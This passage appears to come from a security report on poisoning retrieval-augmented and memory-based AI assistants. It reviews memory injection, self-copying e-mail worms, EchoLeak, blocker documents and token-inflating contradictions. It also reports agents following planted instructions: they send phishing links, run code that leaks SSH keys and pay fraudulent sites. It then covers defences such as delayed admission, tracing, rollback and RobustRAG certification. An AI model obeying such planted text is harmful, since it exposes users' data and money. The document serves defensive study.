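The best-known success rates come from MINJA, an attack that needs no planted document. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that save each question with the reasoning that answered it and show the model the k most similar records as examples. All users share the memory. The attack lets an ordinary user make the agent confuse two patients, so that a question about one returns the other's data.

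The attacker asks plausible questions about the first patient and adds a remark that falsely links the two records. The agent repeats the link in its reasoning and saves that reasoning to memory. Over several questions the attacker shortens the remark until it disappears, but the agent still produces the false link because of the earlier records. The memory then contains an ordinary question followed by false reasoning. When another user asks something similar, the retriever returns that record and the model imitates it. Across agents for shopping, medical records and general questions, Dong and colleagues got malicious records into memory in 98.2% of attempts on average, and the attack then succeeded in 76.8%.

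Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, object that these conditions were idealised, because a working system already has genuine records in its memory. They repeated the attack on a medical agent, first with an empty memory and then with six genuine records, two of them about the patient in question. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% on Llama 3.1 8B. On GPT-4o-mini, the genuine records mostly kept the false ones out of the prompt, much as good passages compete with a planted one in a corpus. On Llama, the false records still reached the prompt, but the model followed the correct examples.

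The objection is sound but rests on little evidence. Sunil and colleagues used one pair of patients, one question and 50 wordings of the false remark. Raising the number of attack questions from two to four made no significant difference, but their agent compared questions by spelling, and an attacker might do better against one that compares embeddings. The results also suggest that memory remains exposed where there are few genuine records, as in a newly installed assistant or in an established one when the subject is a new product.

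Test results are less reassuring once false records are in memory. In *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memory moved 55–67% of responses towards the attacker's goal across ten undefended agents. Without poisoning, the same agents solved 91–97% of their tasks correctly. Records that arrived through a tool's output did more harm than records from a user's input, so the support assistant is at greater risk if it retrieves documents through a tool. A defence that cleans the memory lowered the overall share of responses moved towards the attacker's goal to 27%.

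Published defences do little against this route. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) observes that most of them address attackers who write to memory directly or through queries, as in MINJA. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning, and that agents that readily save and retrieve memories are better at long tasks but give attackers more openings. An attacker can also combine memory with the distributed method. The attack in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) gives an agent several tasks whose saved experiences are harmless individually but harmful in combination.

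### Text that copies itself

Planted text can also leave the system in a reply and enter a second corpus if the recipient has an assistant that indexes incoming mail. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data*, built e-mail assistants in a laboratory to test whether a message could spread this way. They wrote a message instructing the model to copy that message into its output and add private information from other e-mails.

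Cohen and colleagues built mailboxes for 20 employees of the bankrupt company Enron, using 100 real e-mails from its archive for each, and added a hostile message to every mailbox. The e-mail assistants ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash. For the attack to succeed, the retriever had to find the message, and the model had to copy it exactly and disclose private data. With 20 e-mails in the prompt, all three happened in about 20% of cases when the assistant wrote a reply or expanded a draft. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the message would reach a new mailbox about once every five e-mails.

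That rate depends on a set-up that favoured the attacker. The twenty e-mails passed on were a fifth of the mailbox, but an assistant searching thousands of messages would pass on a far smaller share. The hostile message also opened with a paragraph about Enron, which made it resemble much of the company's mail. When it opened with generic greetings instead, the retriever found it far less often.

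In a further test, they passed the message through a chain of 20 assistants and assumed that each one retrieved it. The message survived in more than 90% of cases up to the eleventh assistant and in 40–80% by the twentieth, depending on how many e-mails the prompt contained. Survival also varied by model. With ten e-mails in the prompt, it stayed near 100% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell to 64% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. All of these models are from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

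Such a message keeps spreading only if each infected mailbox infects, on average, more than one other before somebody cleans it. At a 20% success rate per message, each mailbox must send more than five messages to people whose assistants also index their mail. A person checking each draft would probably notice a block of strange instructions and a list of secrets, but the support assistant can send replies that nobody has checked.

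Inside the company, planted text can spread even if it contains no instruction to copy itself. If the ticket system stores the assistant's replies and the nightly job indexes them, a reply that repeats the false refund address enters the index the next night as the company's own text. A rule that allows text from company authors would accept it, and deleting the customer's original ticket would leave every copy in place.

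Cohen and colleagues argue that admitting only text from trusted authors would prevent both poisoning and worms. An e-mail assistant would then have to exclude everything its user receives, which would defeat much of its purpose. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes a less drastic rule for memory. New entries stay in a separate, untrusted store until software outside the model promotes them, and that software promotes only structured entries with little authority. This limits what the memory can express. For example, a note could record that a case concerned a refund but couldn't specify where the assistant should send the money.

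### The exposure window

How much harm a planted document does depends on how long it remains available. The exposure window is the time from when the document becomes retrievable until the company removes it. If the retriever returns the document for λ questions a day, the window lasts W days and each retrieval succeeds with probability p, then

expected successes = λ × W × p

Suppose the false refund page matches 40 questions a day and reaches the model each time, and 5% of those answers send a customer to the false address. If staff take 10 days to remove the page, the expected number of successes is 40 × 10 × 0.05 = 20. If they take two days, it is 4.

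Removing a page faster helps less when the attacker needs to succeed only once. If the 80 retrievals in two days are independent, the chance of at least one success is still 98%. Staff would have to remove the page within about eight hours to bring that chance below 50%.

Copies in the assistant's memory prolong the attack after the company deletes the page. If the assistant has saved the address in a note, and the retriever returns that note for 10 questions a day over the next 60 days, the same 5% success rate gives another 30 expected successes, so the company would suffer more harm after deleting the page than before.

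In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish unvetted exposure from poisoning exposure. Unvetted exposure is the time during which the system can return an unchecked document. Poisoning exposure is the time during which it can return a malicious one, and corresponds to the exposure window. A company can limit unvetted exposure by design because it controls when checks happen, but it can limit poisoning exposure only if those checks also recognise malicious text.

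### Delayed admission

The simplest way to avoid unvetted exposure is to keep every new document out of the results until it has passed a check. Systems that index text within moments of its arrival may not be able to wait. For these, Xu, Zhou and colleagues propose a compromise:

1. A new document becomes retrievable at once, with a provisional status and a deadline.
2. A checker examines it in the background. If the checker approves it before the deadline, it becomes trusted.
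3. If the deadline passes first, a separate scheduler hides the document.
4. If approval comes later, the document returns as trusted.

This gives the bound

E_u ≤ T_p + δ

where E_u is the unvetted exposure, T_p the time allowed before the deadline, and δ the delay until hiding takes effect. The scheduler must not share a queue with the checker. In a simulation with a backlog of 50 times the deadline, a shared queue let unchecked documents stay visible for 50 times as long as intended, so an attacker could extend the window simply by flooding the system with text to check.

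The main experiment used 600 newsgroup posts and planted passages that repeated target questions. The checker's verdicts were always correct but late, because of a backlog. Over five runs, the median number of times that the retriever returned a planted passage was:

| Policy | Planted passages returned |
|---|---|
| No check | 49 |
| Visible at once, checked later, no deadline | 34 |
| Visible at once, hidden after one second unless approved | 7 |
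| Hidden until approved | 0 |

The deadline made no difference when the checker kept up, since both policies with later checks returned three. But it makes access to genuine text less reliable. Hiding documents until approval delayed genuine ones by 0.62 seconds normally and 6.3 seconds under backlog, while the deadline system showed them within three milliseconds. During the backlog, though, the deadline system removed every genuine test document before the checker reached it, and those that came back did so after a typical gap of 5.3 seconds.

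These results concern timing, but a real checker also makes mistakes. Xu, Zhou and colleagues tuned a detector on one style of planted text. It caught 125 of 128 examples of that style but only 4 of 64 in another, and it wrongly rejected 65 of 320 genuine documents. Once the detector has approved a planted document, the deadline no longer applies. The tests also end at retrieval, so they don't measure how many of the returned passages would have misled a model.

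For the support assistant, hiding documents until approval is the better choice, because they already wait for the nightly job and the check adds only six seconds. If the checker is a person who needs two days, a safety warning in a partner's manual would reach customers two days late. The company may therefore want a faster route for urgent revisions, with a named person who approves each one.

If the company holds every ticket for seven days before indexing it, a customer who revises the text after each result gets about 13 attempts in 90 days instead of 90. The delay hardly affects an attacker whose document stays inactive until a trigger occurs.

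### Tracing and rollback

When a customer reports a false refund address, the company has to find the text that caused it. A versioned index, which keeps earlier states of the corpus, lets staff ask the same question of the index from any past night. If the answer was right 30 nights ago and is wrong today, they can find the night it changed in at most five tries by halving the range of nights each time. Researchers have built versioned indexes mainly to answer questions about the past, and Xu, Zhou and colleagues note that this work doesn't consider attackers.

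*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a method for tracing an error to the words that caused it. The method records the exact passages in the prompt for every answer. When somebody flags an answer, it masks suspicious stretches of text and runs the model again. If the error disappears, the masked words were probably responsible. The method works with commercial models because it needs no access to their internals, and staff can remove one false sentence without losing the genuine procedure around it. But it depends on an honest report, so planted text can keep affecting answers until somebody notices the error. Cui and Liu also recognise that several passages may jointly support an answer. If a claim is spread over five tickets, masking one may change nothing.

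Searching for agreement between passages can catch such coordination, but it also raises false alarms. The method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for words that strongly influence the model and recur across the retrieved documents. In a balanced setting, it detected 88% of *PoisonedRAG* attacks on average and raised false alarms on 13% of clean results. When several genuine documents agreed on the right answer, false alarms rose to 39%, though this test had only 17 questions. The method also needs access to the model's parameters, and it might miss documents that hint at the false answer without naming it.

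Once staff have found one planted document, they must decide how much else to remove. Xu, Zhou and colleagues label every passage with its source, version and batch, so that an operator can withdraw all related passages without rebuilding the index. They tested withdrawing everything from the source, everything from the batch, and only the identified items. Each option removed all the planted text, but genuine content made up about 83% of what was removed by source, 43% by batch and 0% by identified item. The narrowest option looks best only because the experimenters knew every planted item. A company that finds one false page in a partner's manual doesn't know whether there are others, and may have to withdraw all 40 manuals until someone has read them.

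Removal also has to last. The next nightly run will index the false text again if it is still on the public web page, and restoring a backup can bring it back months later. Xu, Zhou and colleagues therefore advise keeping a permanent record of withdrawn items and applying it after every restoration or rebuild.

The table below assesses these measures against the four uses of time. The assessments are inferences from how the measures work, since no single study has tested them all.

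| Measure | Changed after review | Waits for a trigger | Spread over documents | Copied into memory or replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index the reviewed copy | Closes the gap | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Delay admission until checked | Works if every change counts as new | Works if the check reads the text itself | Weak if the check reads one document at a time | Works only if it covers notes and replies |
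| Versioned index | Shows what changed and when | Helps after the first bad answer | Harder, as the answer may shift gradually | Helps if memory has versions too |
| Tracing | Finds the changed text | Finds it after the first bad answer | May miss it if it masks one passage at a time | Finds the copy, but not its origin |
| Rollback by source or batch | Restores the earlier version | Removes the document once found | Misses parts from other sources | Leaves copies unless they carry the source's label |

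Memory is the hardest to clean, because usually only the passages in the index have labels, and the assistant's saved notes don't. The company could give each note the labels of every passage the assistant had read when it wrote the note, and withdraw the note if any of those passages is withdrawn. In the refund example, the false page was in the prompt for 400 answers over 10 days. If the assistant saved a note each time, staff would have to delete or reread 400 notes to be sure of removing the 20 or so that repeat the false address.

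## What the attacker can achieve

A false refund address in a saved note has no effect until the assistant uses it. The effect then depends on the planted text and on what the company has connected to the assistant. Published attacks have produced wrong answers, refusals, leaks of private data and unauthorised actions, but most of the evidence comes from laboratories.

### Wrong answers

*PoisonedRAG* and the attacks that followed it plant a false answer to a chosen question. Chang and colleagues also measured how often 12 open models followed the cruder instruction from their retrieval tests, to answer "Yes" whatever the question. They excluded questions the system already answered with "Yes". Success rates averaged about 65% and ranged from 10% to 100% across combinations of model and corpus. Models trained to follow instructions were generally easier to attack, and larger models were no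 safer. But none of these models has more than 32 billion parameters, and the same kind of attack succeeded at most 16% of the time against an agent built on GPT-4o.

Plausible falsehoods last longer than obvious errors. A customer who asks how to get a refund and reads "Yes" will know that something is wrong. Some website owners have a commercial reason to plant plausible falsehoods. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, added results from two search engines for internet servers, and confirmed 15,387 injected instructions. Of these, 1,521 were meant to improve somebody's reputation. Most of them promoted a product or other content, or told the model to cite the page as an authority or write a positive review. Another 48 promoted job applicants to systems that screen applications.

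Wrong answers cause harm when readers act on them. The customer with the damaged pump could check the refund address by phone, but has little reason to doubt the company's own assistant.

### Refusals and inflated costs

An attacker can also stop the assistant from answering a particular question. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls a text planted for this purpose a "blocker document". Part of the text gets it retrieved, and the rest leads the model to reply that it lacks the information or that an answer would be unsafe. One of the paper's methods needs no planted instruction and no knowledge of the embedding model or the language model. It repeatedly changes the text and keeps the changes that bring the system's reply closer to a refusal, so it suits an attacker who can keep trying and can read the replies.

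Blocker documents exploit behaviour that developers want. A support assistant should admit when its documents don't cover a question, and the log entry looks the same whether or not an attacker caused the admission. The company could compare the share of unanswered questions on each subject from week to week. A sudden rise in unanswered refund questions, while the genuine refund procedure is still in the index, would justify a closer look.

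*CODE*, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, makes a reasoning model generate more tokens by planting a passage that contains a contradiction. The passage might claim that exactly two of three statements are true but give evidence that supports only one. The model keeps returning to the conflict, generating tokens each time. The tests used 200 numerical questions from each of two datasets. Each question had one planted passage, which the retriever always returned.

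On the first dataset, GPT-5.1 used an average of 447 reasoning tokens per question without the attack and 3,376 with it. Qwen-Plus's average rose from 2,252 to 55,665, almost 25 times as many and the largest increase in the study. Accuracy went up in every comparison, perhaps because one of the planted statements contains the reference answer. Telling the model to be brief or filtering the passages reduced token use, but the attacked systems still used 2.1 to 14.6 times as many tokens as normal.

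For the support assistant, the damage depends on how many questions cause it to retrieve the passage. Suppose 40 of 1,000 daily questions do, and all questions normally cost the same. An increase like that of GPT-5.1 would raise the total reasoning bill by 26%, and one like that of Qwen-Plus by 95%. A company might attribute the smaller increase to harder questions. It can cap the tokens for each answer, but if the model reaches the cap before finishing, the customer gets no answer and the attacker has achieved a refusal instead.

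Disruption is also the most common aim on the public web, accounting for 8,894 of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found. Nearly all of those are requests for nonsense such as random numbers. Google found a page designed to lure AI readers to a second page, which sends endless text. Many of the people who write such instructions seem to want automated visitors to leave their sites alone, but the instructions can still disrupt an assistant that indexes the pages for customers.

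### EchoLeak and the disclosure of private data

The best-documented leak in a commercial product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their organisation's files. According to United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Copilot could draw on e-mails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations. The attacker needed no account and only had to send one e-mail.

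*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives Aim Labs' account of the flaw it discovered and calls the technique an "LLM Scope Violation". An outsider's text leads the model to use data the outsider has no right to see. The model can read the data legitimately because the employee can, so checking the employee's permissions reveals nothing wrong.

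The attacker then needed a way to get the data out. Willison (2025), in a comment published under the same title, groups EchoLeak with attacks he had already seen in about a dozen products, in which the model puts private data into the address of a link and the data reaches the attacker's server when the user clicks. EchoLeak needed no click because it used an image, which the user's software loads automatically. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) lists several defences that the e-mail had to get past, including Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and a step that removes links from replies.

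"Zero-click" means that the victim didn't have to open the e-mail, follow a link or download anything. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack didn't rely on any specific user behaviour. But somebody still had to ask Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the e-mail. The same is true of any planted document, and an attacker who waits long enough can expect an employee to ask such a question.

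Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, according to Information Security Buzz. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 (TechRepublic, *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*). The discoverers published the details only after the fix (SiliconANGLE, *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2025). RedGem's *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* says there is no evidence of malicious use. This is mildly reassuring, but victims would have seen little more than a normal reply.

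Layered defences like Microsoft's protect less against an attacker who gets feedback. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has three independent defences and a new text has a 10% chance of getting past each. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack succeeded, and starts afresh each time, needs about 1,000 attempts on average. One who can tell which defence stopped the text, and keep the part that already works, needs about ten attempts per defence, or 30 in total. Anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant and make those attempts on their own mailbox.

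A fix on the provider's servers makes this preparation useless to every attacker at once if it removes the cause, but much of the preparation remains useful if the fix only blocks one route. Ravia reports that Aim Labs disclosed several attack chains to Microsoft.

### How tools turn an answer into an action

Willison attributes such leaks to a combination of three things: access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. The support assistant has been exposed to outsiders' text from the beginning, and the company adds the other two as it makes the assistant more useful. Each addition gives the attacker another of the conditions a leak requires.

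| What the assistant can do | What a planted page could cause | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from manuals | A reply with a false refund address | A customer who believes it |
| Read customers' records | A reply with another customer's details | An account in which to read the reply |
| Show images from any web address | The details reach the attacker's server | Somebody to ask a suitable question |
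| Send e-mail to anyone | The false address or private details go out by e-mail | The same |
| Issue refunds | Money goes to the attacker | The same, and an account to receive it |

The attack in the first row succeeds only if a person makes a mistake. In the last three rows, the customer who asks the question may never see what went wrong.

Chang and colleagues tested several of these outcomes on the same collection of mail. They took one employee's mailbox from the Enron archive and had a language model write ten questions the employee might often ask, such as how a deal goes through to broker confirmation. For each question, they planted one e-mail among the genuine ones. It opened with a ten-token trigger and the question, followed by the malicious instruction. They ran every test five times.

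In the simpler set-up, a single agent could search the mail, look up contacts, send messages and run Python code. In the other, a coordinating agent divided the work among specialised agents, including one that wrote code and one that ran it. The most serious instruction was to run a script that sent the attacker the user's SSH keys, which are files that give access to other computers.

| Set-up and outcome | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
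|---|---|---|
| One agent gives a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| One agent sends an e-mail with a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| One agent sends a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| One agent runs the attacker's code | 2% | 22% |
| Several agents run the attacker's code | 80% | 36% |

In the last row, the user only asked for an ordinary summary of e-mails on some topic, and the system built on GPT-4o sent out the keys in 80% of trials. (The abstract says "over 80%", but the detailed result is 80%, with a standard deviation of seven percentage points.)

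The table shows that a harmful action can be easier to cause than a wrong answer. GPT-4o usually refused to give a fixed answer but almost always sent the phishing link to all contacts. Sending mail is routine for an e-mail agent, and each message may look harmless on its own. Chang and colleagues used a different instruction for each outcome, so the wording may explain part of the difference.

GPT-4o's caution about code also disappeared when several agents shared the work. Chang and colleagues suggest that this happened because the agent that ran the script received the Python code from another agent, without the hostile e-mail or the user's question, and so had no reason to treat it as suspicious. Their explanation is plausible but untested, and they had also adapted the planted instruction to the new set-up, which could have contributed to the result. If they are right, a company that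 divides its assistant into specialised agents may remove the context that one of them would have needed to detect the attack.

The experiment also shows that putting the hostile text directly into the prompt can give a higher or lower success rate than planting it for retrieval. With several agents and GPT-4o, direct insertion succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 80% for the e-mail that had to be retrieved first. In other configurations, direct insertion had the higher rate. The exact differences matter less than the fact that they go both ways, because the results varied considerably between repetitions and the sample was small, with ten questions from one mailbox.

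### Newer models

The 80% figure is for GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024, so it is a poor guide to a system built today. The results for Claude Opus 5 described earlier suggest that the best current models follow planted instructions much less often, but those tests didn't use a comparable workflow.

Tests from 2026 cover parts of the path. In August, Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reported a laboratory test at Forcepoint, with success criteria fixed in advance, in which hidden text in an e-mail took over a summariser that had no safeguards. The summariser received the hostile e-mail directly, so the test does not show whether a search would have found it.

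Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the instructions they had found on real websites and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They tested four versions of each page, for 5,200 runs in total. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs when they received only the page's text, but in 1.1% when they received the full HTML, where the code shows that a passage is hidden. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of runs on plain text. In six runs, a model warned about the injection but still followed it.

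Hidden text matters for the support assistant because its nightly job extracts the text from each page and discards the rest. A sentence the page's owner has hidden from human visitors then looks like any other. The company could have the job drop any text a browser wouldn't display, but that wouldn't stop false statements in visible text.

The test closest to an unauthorised action used a real fraudulent website. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes an agent with a browser and a payment tool. The security company ran the agent in a sandbox with each of 26 models, and four made the payment the site demanded: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The agent had no spending limit, but one might not have helped because the site asked for only $3. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model, so some of the other 22 might have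 paid on another attempt.

None of these tests gives a leading 2026 model tools that can do damage and also makes the planted documents compete with genuine ones. Until one does, the company can't simply replace the 80% with a newer figure.

### What the April reports found on the public web

The company's threat model assumes an attacker who spends 90 days rehearsing attacks, planting documents, watching the results and revising. Most of the evidence on whether such attackers exist, as opposed to what they could do, comes from searches of the public web.

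Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that stores a snapshot of 2–3 billion web pages every month. A program picked out pages containing typical phrases from known injections. Most of these were articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to classify each text by purpose, and people then checked the results. The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to improve a site's standing in AI search and attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete a user's files.

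Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the increase could be dozens of cases or thousands. Google considers the attacks unsophisticated and finds few signs that anyone was using the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

In April 2026, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written by Sewani for Forcepoint, described ten injections found on live websites. One gave full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal transfer, another directed donations to a payment page, and a third gave a command to delete files. Sewani points out that the same text is a low risk to an AI that can only summarise but a high risk to one that can send e-mail, run commands or make payments.

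Some of the ten look less threatening on inspection and may not be the work of criminals, even though they were on live sites. One asks for a poem about corn and another for repeated mentions of cows, which Google would probably have counted as pranks. The one that asks for a secret key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle.

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* concludes that neither team found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani, however, argues that identical templates on several sites point to organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues also found heavy reuse, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of all instances, but people can copy a well-known phrase without being organised. One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, and an unusual header field, invisible to visitors, carried injections on 1,017.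 If these are largely the same hosts, the simplest explanation is that somebody copied or centrally managed one configuration.

In the larger study, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 of 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, or about eight in a million. Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions in their full collection tried to obtain private data. Site operators wrote about 81% of the injections in Common Crawl, while under 2% came from users' comments and other posts. For the support assistant, a site owner who changes a page is therefore a better-documented threat than a stranger who posts on a forum.

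Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. This doesn't mean that two-thirds of injections last a year, because the method starts from pages that still had one in October 2025 and misses any that had disappeared. It also doesn't show that anyone was improving the text, because a forgotten prank would look just as persistent as a careful attack.

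### What later reports changed

In July 2026, Zscaler described two campaigns that required more preparation. The site that demanded $3 posed as documentation for a Python package. Its operator filled it with search terms so that developers' agents would find it, and put the demand in both hidden text and structured data meant for search engines. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, notes that the site also tried to defraud human developers.

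Zscaler traced the site to an account on the code-hosting service GitHub with ten repositories, each linked to a similar site. According to SC Media, other sites in the group asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or to download market analyses. One operator coordinated the sites on a modest scale and dealt with the retrieval problem, which most pranksters ignore. It is unclear whether the operation made any money from AI agents. The cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier fraud.

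The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The fake site contained hidden instructions for AI systems to treat it as the official one. Two of the 26 models accepted the fake site as official, GPT-5.4 when given it with other web sources and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when given it alone. When Zscaler included the genuine site, no model accepted the fake one. A company that keeps the genuine refund procedure in its index gives its assistant the same kind of reference, if the retriever returns it.

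Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, before the April reports by Google and Forcepoint, is some evidence that not all attackers are amateurs. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the report documents 22 techniques and the first observed case of an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. Someone who wants an advertisement approved has a reason to keep trying and can see the result each time, so this case fits the iterating attacker better than anything in the April reports.

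These reports document people who plant text and wait, and at least one who runs several variants side by side, but nobody who measures the results and refines the text over months. Web scans are poorly suited to finding such a person because they search for familiar phrases, and a false refund procedure contains none. They also don't cover customer tickets, staff mail, partners' manuals or an attacker's rehearsals on a private copy of the system. The scans are therefore good evidence that crude attacks are rare on the open web, but weak evidence about patient ones.

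### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in dozens of languages, is the clearest real example of patience, although it involves no instructions to a model. Few people read the sites. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, estimated that they publish 3.6 million articles a year and suggested that the articles might be intended for programs that collect text for AI systems. It called this practice LLM grooming.

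In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of their responses, and seven of the ten linked to articles from the network. If the sites caused those answers, this was large-scale knowledge poisoning of public search results.

*LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation. In tests of four chatbots, 5% of responses repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mainly when the question was about a claim that reliable outlets had hardly covered. On this view, the chatbots cited the network because they found little else, and the network's many articles had not changed what they said about well-covered subjects.

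Much of the gap between a third and 5% probably comes from the questions asked. NewsGuard started from claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts assumed the falsehood was true or imitated a user who wanted propaganda. It therefore measured how chatbots handle difficult cases, and its results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would encounter the network's claims. NewsGuard dates the network to April 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, so its operators probably didn't start it to influence chatbots.

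The two explanations differ on the operators' intentions and how far their influence reaches, but both fit the same retrieval mechanism. An article on a subject with little reliable coverage has few competing documents in the corpus, so it can rank well without any tuning. The operators also don't need to predict which subjects people will ask about if thousands of new articles appear every day and stay online.

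Someone attacking the support assistant could do the same on a small scale by filing plausible tickets about every discontinued pump in the catalogue. Most of these tickets would never affect an answer. Adding correct documents about those pumps would again help the company more than investigating whether the tickets were part of a campaign.

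## What a certificate for retrieval proves, and which premises time undermines

Adding correct documents makes it harder for planted ones to reach the model, but some will still get through. A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds for every attack within a stated limit. For retrieval systems, that limit is usually k', the maximum number of hostile passages among the top-k. The best-known example is RobustRAG, the defence for which Xiang and colleagues defined the all-knowing attacker described earlier. Its proof removes the benefit of trying again with better wording, but it depends on premises that a patient attacker can try to make false instead.

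### Separate answers, combined safely

An ordinary assistant puts all k passages into one prompt, so a single hostile passage can change what the model makes of the others. RobustRAG works differently:

1. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, by default with one passage in each.
2. The language model answers the question from each group separately, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.
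3. A program combines the answers in a way that limits the influence of each group.

The program can combine multiple-choice answers by counting votes, but free-text answers are harder to combine because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". Xiang and colleagues offer two solutions. One extracts the keywords from each answer and keeps only those that appear in enough answers. The model then answers the question again from these keywords, without seeing any passage. A keyword counts only once per answer, so an attacker gains nothing by planting a passage that makes the model repeat a word.

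The other solution combines the answers while the model is generating them. For each next token, it adds up the probabilities the model assigns when it reads each group. No probability is greater than 1, so one hostile group can add at most 1 to any token's total. If the leading token is far enough ahead, the hostile groups can't change which token comes next.

Because it separates the passages, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long per question as ordinary RAG in most of the tests with ten passages. It also can't combine facts from two manuals if the passages containing them are in different groups. Larger groups help, but they leave fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of up to three make four groups, and two hostile passages in different groups then spoil half of them.

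### τ-robustness

Xiang and colleagues state their guarantee for one question at a time. Let r' be the system's reply under attack, a the correct answer, and M a function that scores the reply against that answer. The defence has τ-robustness for the question if

M(r', a) ≥ τ

for every reply r' that the system could give when an attacker injects k' passages with any content at any rank. The score τ (the Greek letter tau) is therefore a floor on quality. When replies are simply right or wrong, τ is 1 if the reply is right under every such attack, and 0 if the proof can't rule out a wrong one. The share of test questions with a τ of 1 is the certified accuracy.

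No program can try every text an attacker could inject, because there are infinitely many. The proof relies instead on the limited ways those texts can change the combined answer. When answers are combined by keyword, some keywords appear in so many genuine answers that they will be kept whatever the attacker does, and others appear in so few that k' hostile answers can't get them kept. The attacker controls only the keywords in between. The certification program runs the model on every possible selection of these and records the worst reply. If there are more than about 15 such keywords, there are too many selections to check, and the program records a τ of 0.

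In the main test, the system retrieved ten passages and the attacker controlled one of them. On 100 questions from RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about the news, the keyword version built on the small open model Mistral-7B had a clean accuracy of 71% and a certified accuracy of 38%. Ordinary RAG had a clean accuracy of 69% and no certified accuracy. On a multiple-choice version of the dataset, where RobustRAG only has to count votes, clean accuracy was 81% and certified accuracy was 71%.

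The 38% is a lower bound on accuracy, so attacks don't necessarily succeed on the other 62% of questions. When Xiang and colleagues attacked the same system with prompt injection and with *PoisonedRAG*, it still answered 72% of the questions correctly. Its accuracy on these 100 questions under the best possible attack must therefore be between 38% and 72%. An attacker who keeps trying may reduce accuracy from 72%, but not below 38% with one passage.

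### A vote among ten passages

The multiple-choice case is simple enough to work by hand. Suppose a user asks for the highest mountain, and the system retrieves ten genuine passages. In rank order, the answers from them are

E, E, K, E, E, K, E, E, abstain, E

where E stands for Everest, K for K2, and "abstain" for a passage that doesn't answer the question. Everest wins by seven votes to two.

An attacker who injects k' passages pushes out the k' lowest-ranked genuine ones, because the system still passes on only ten. The injected passages can then all vote for the runner-up. Everest is certain to win only if its lead among the remaining genuine passages is greater than k'.

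| Hostile passages (k') | Genuine votes left, E to K | Genuine lead | Result if every hostile passage votes K | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 to 2 | 4 | 6 to 3 | Holds |
| 2 | 6 to 2 | 4 | 6 to 4 | Holds |
| 3 | 5 to 2 | 3 | 5 to 5 | Fails |
| 4 | 4 to 2 | 2 | 4 to 6 | Fails |

The lead stays at 4 when the second hostile passage arrives because that passage replaces one that had abstained. With three hostile passages, the vote can tie, so the proof no longer guarantees the right answer.

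The attacker benefits here from two genuine passages that were already wrong. An attacker who wanted the answer "Mount Fuji", which no genuine passage mentions, would need four hostile passages for a tie and five to win. A company can therefore strengthen a certificate by correcting ordinary mistakes in its corpus.

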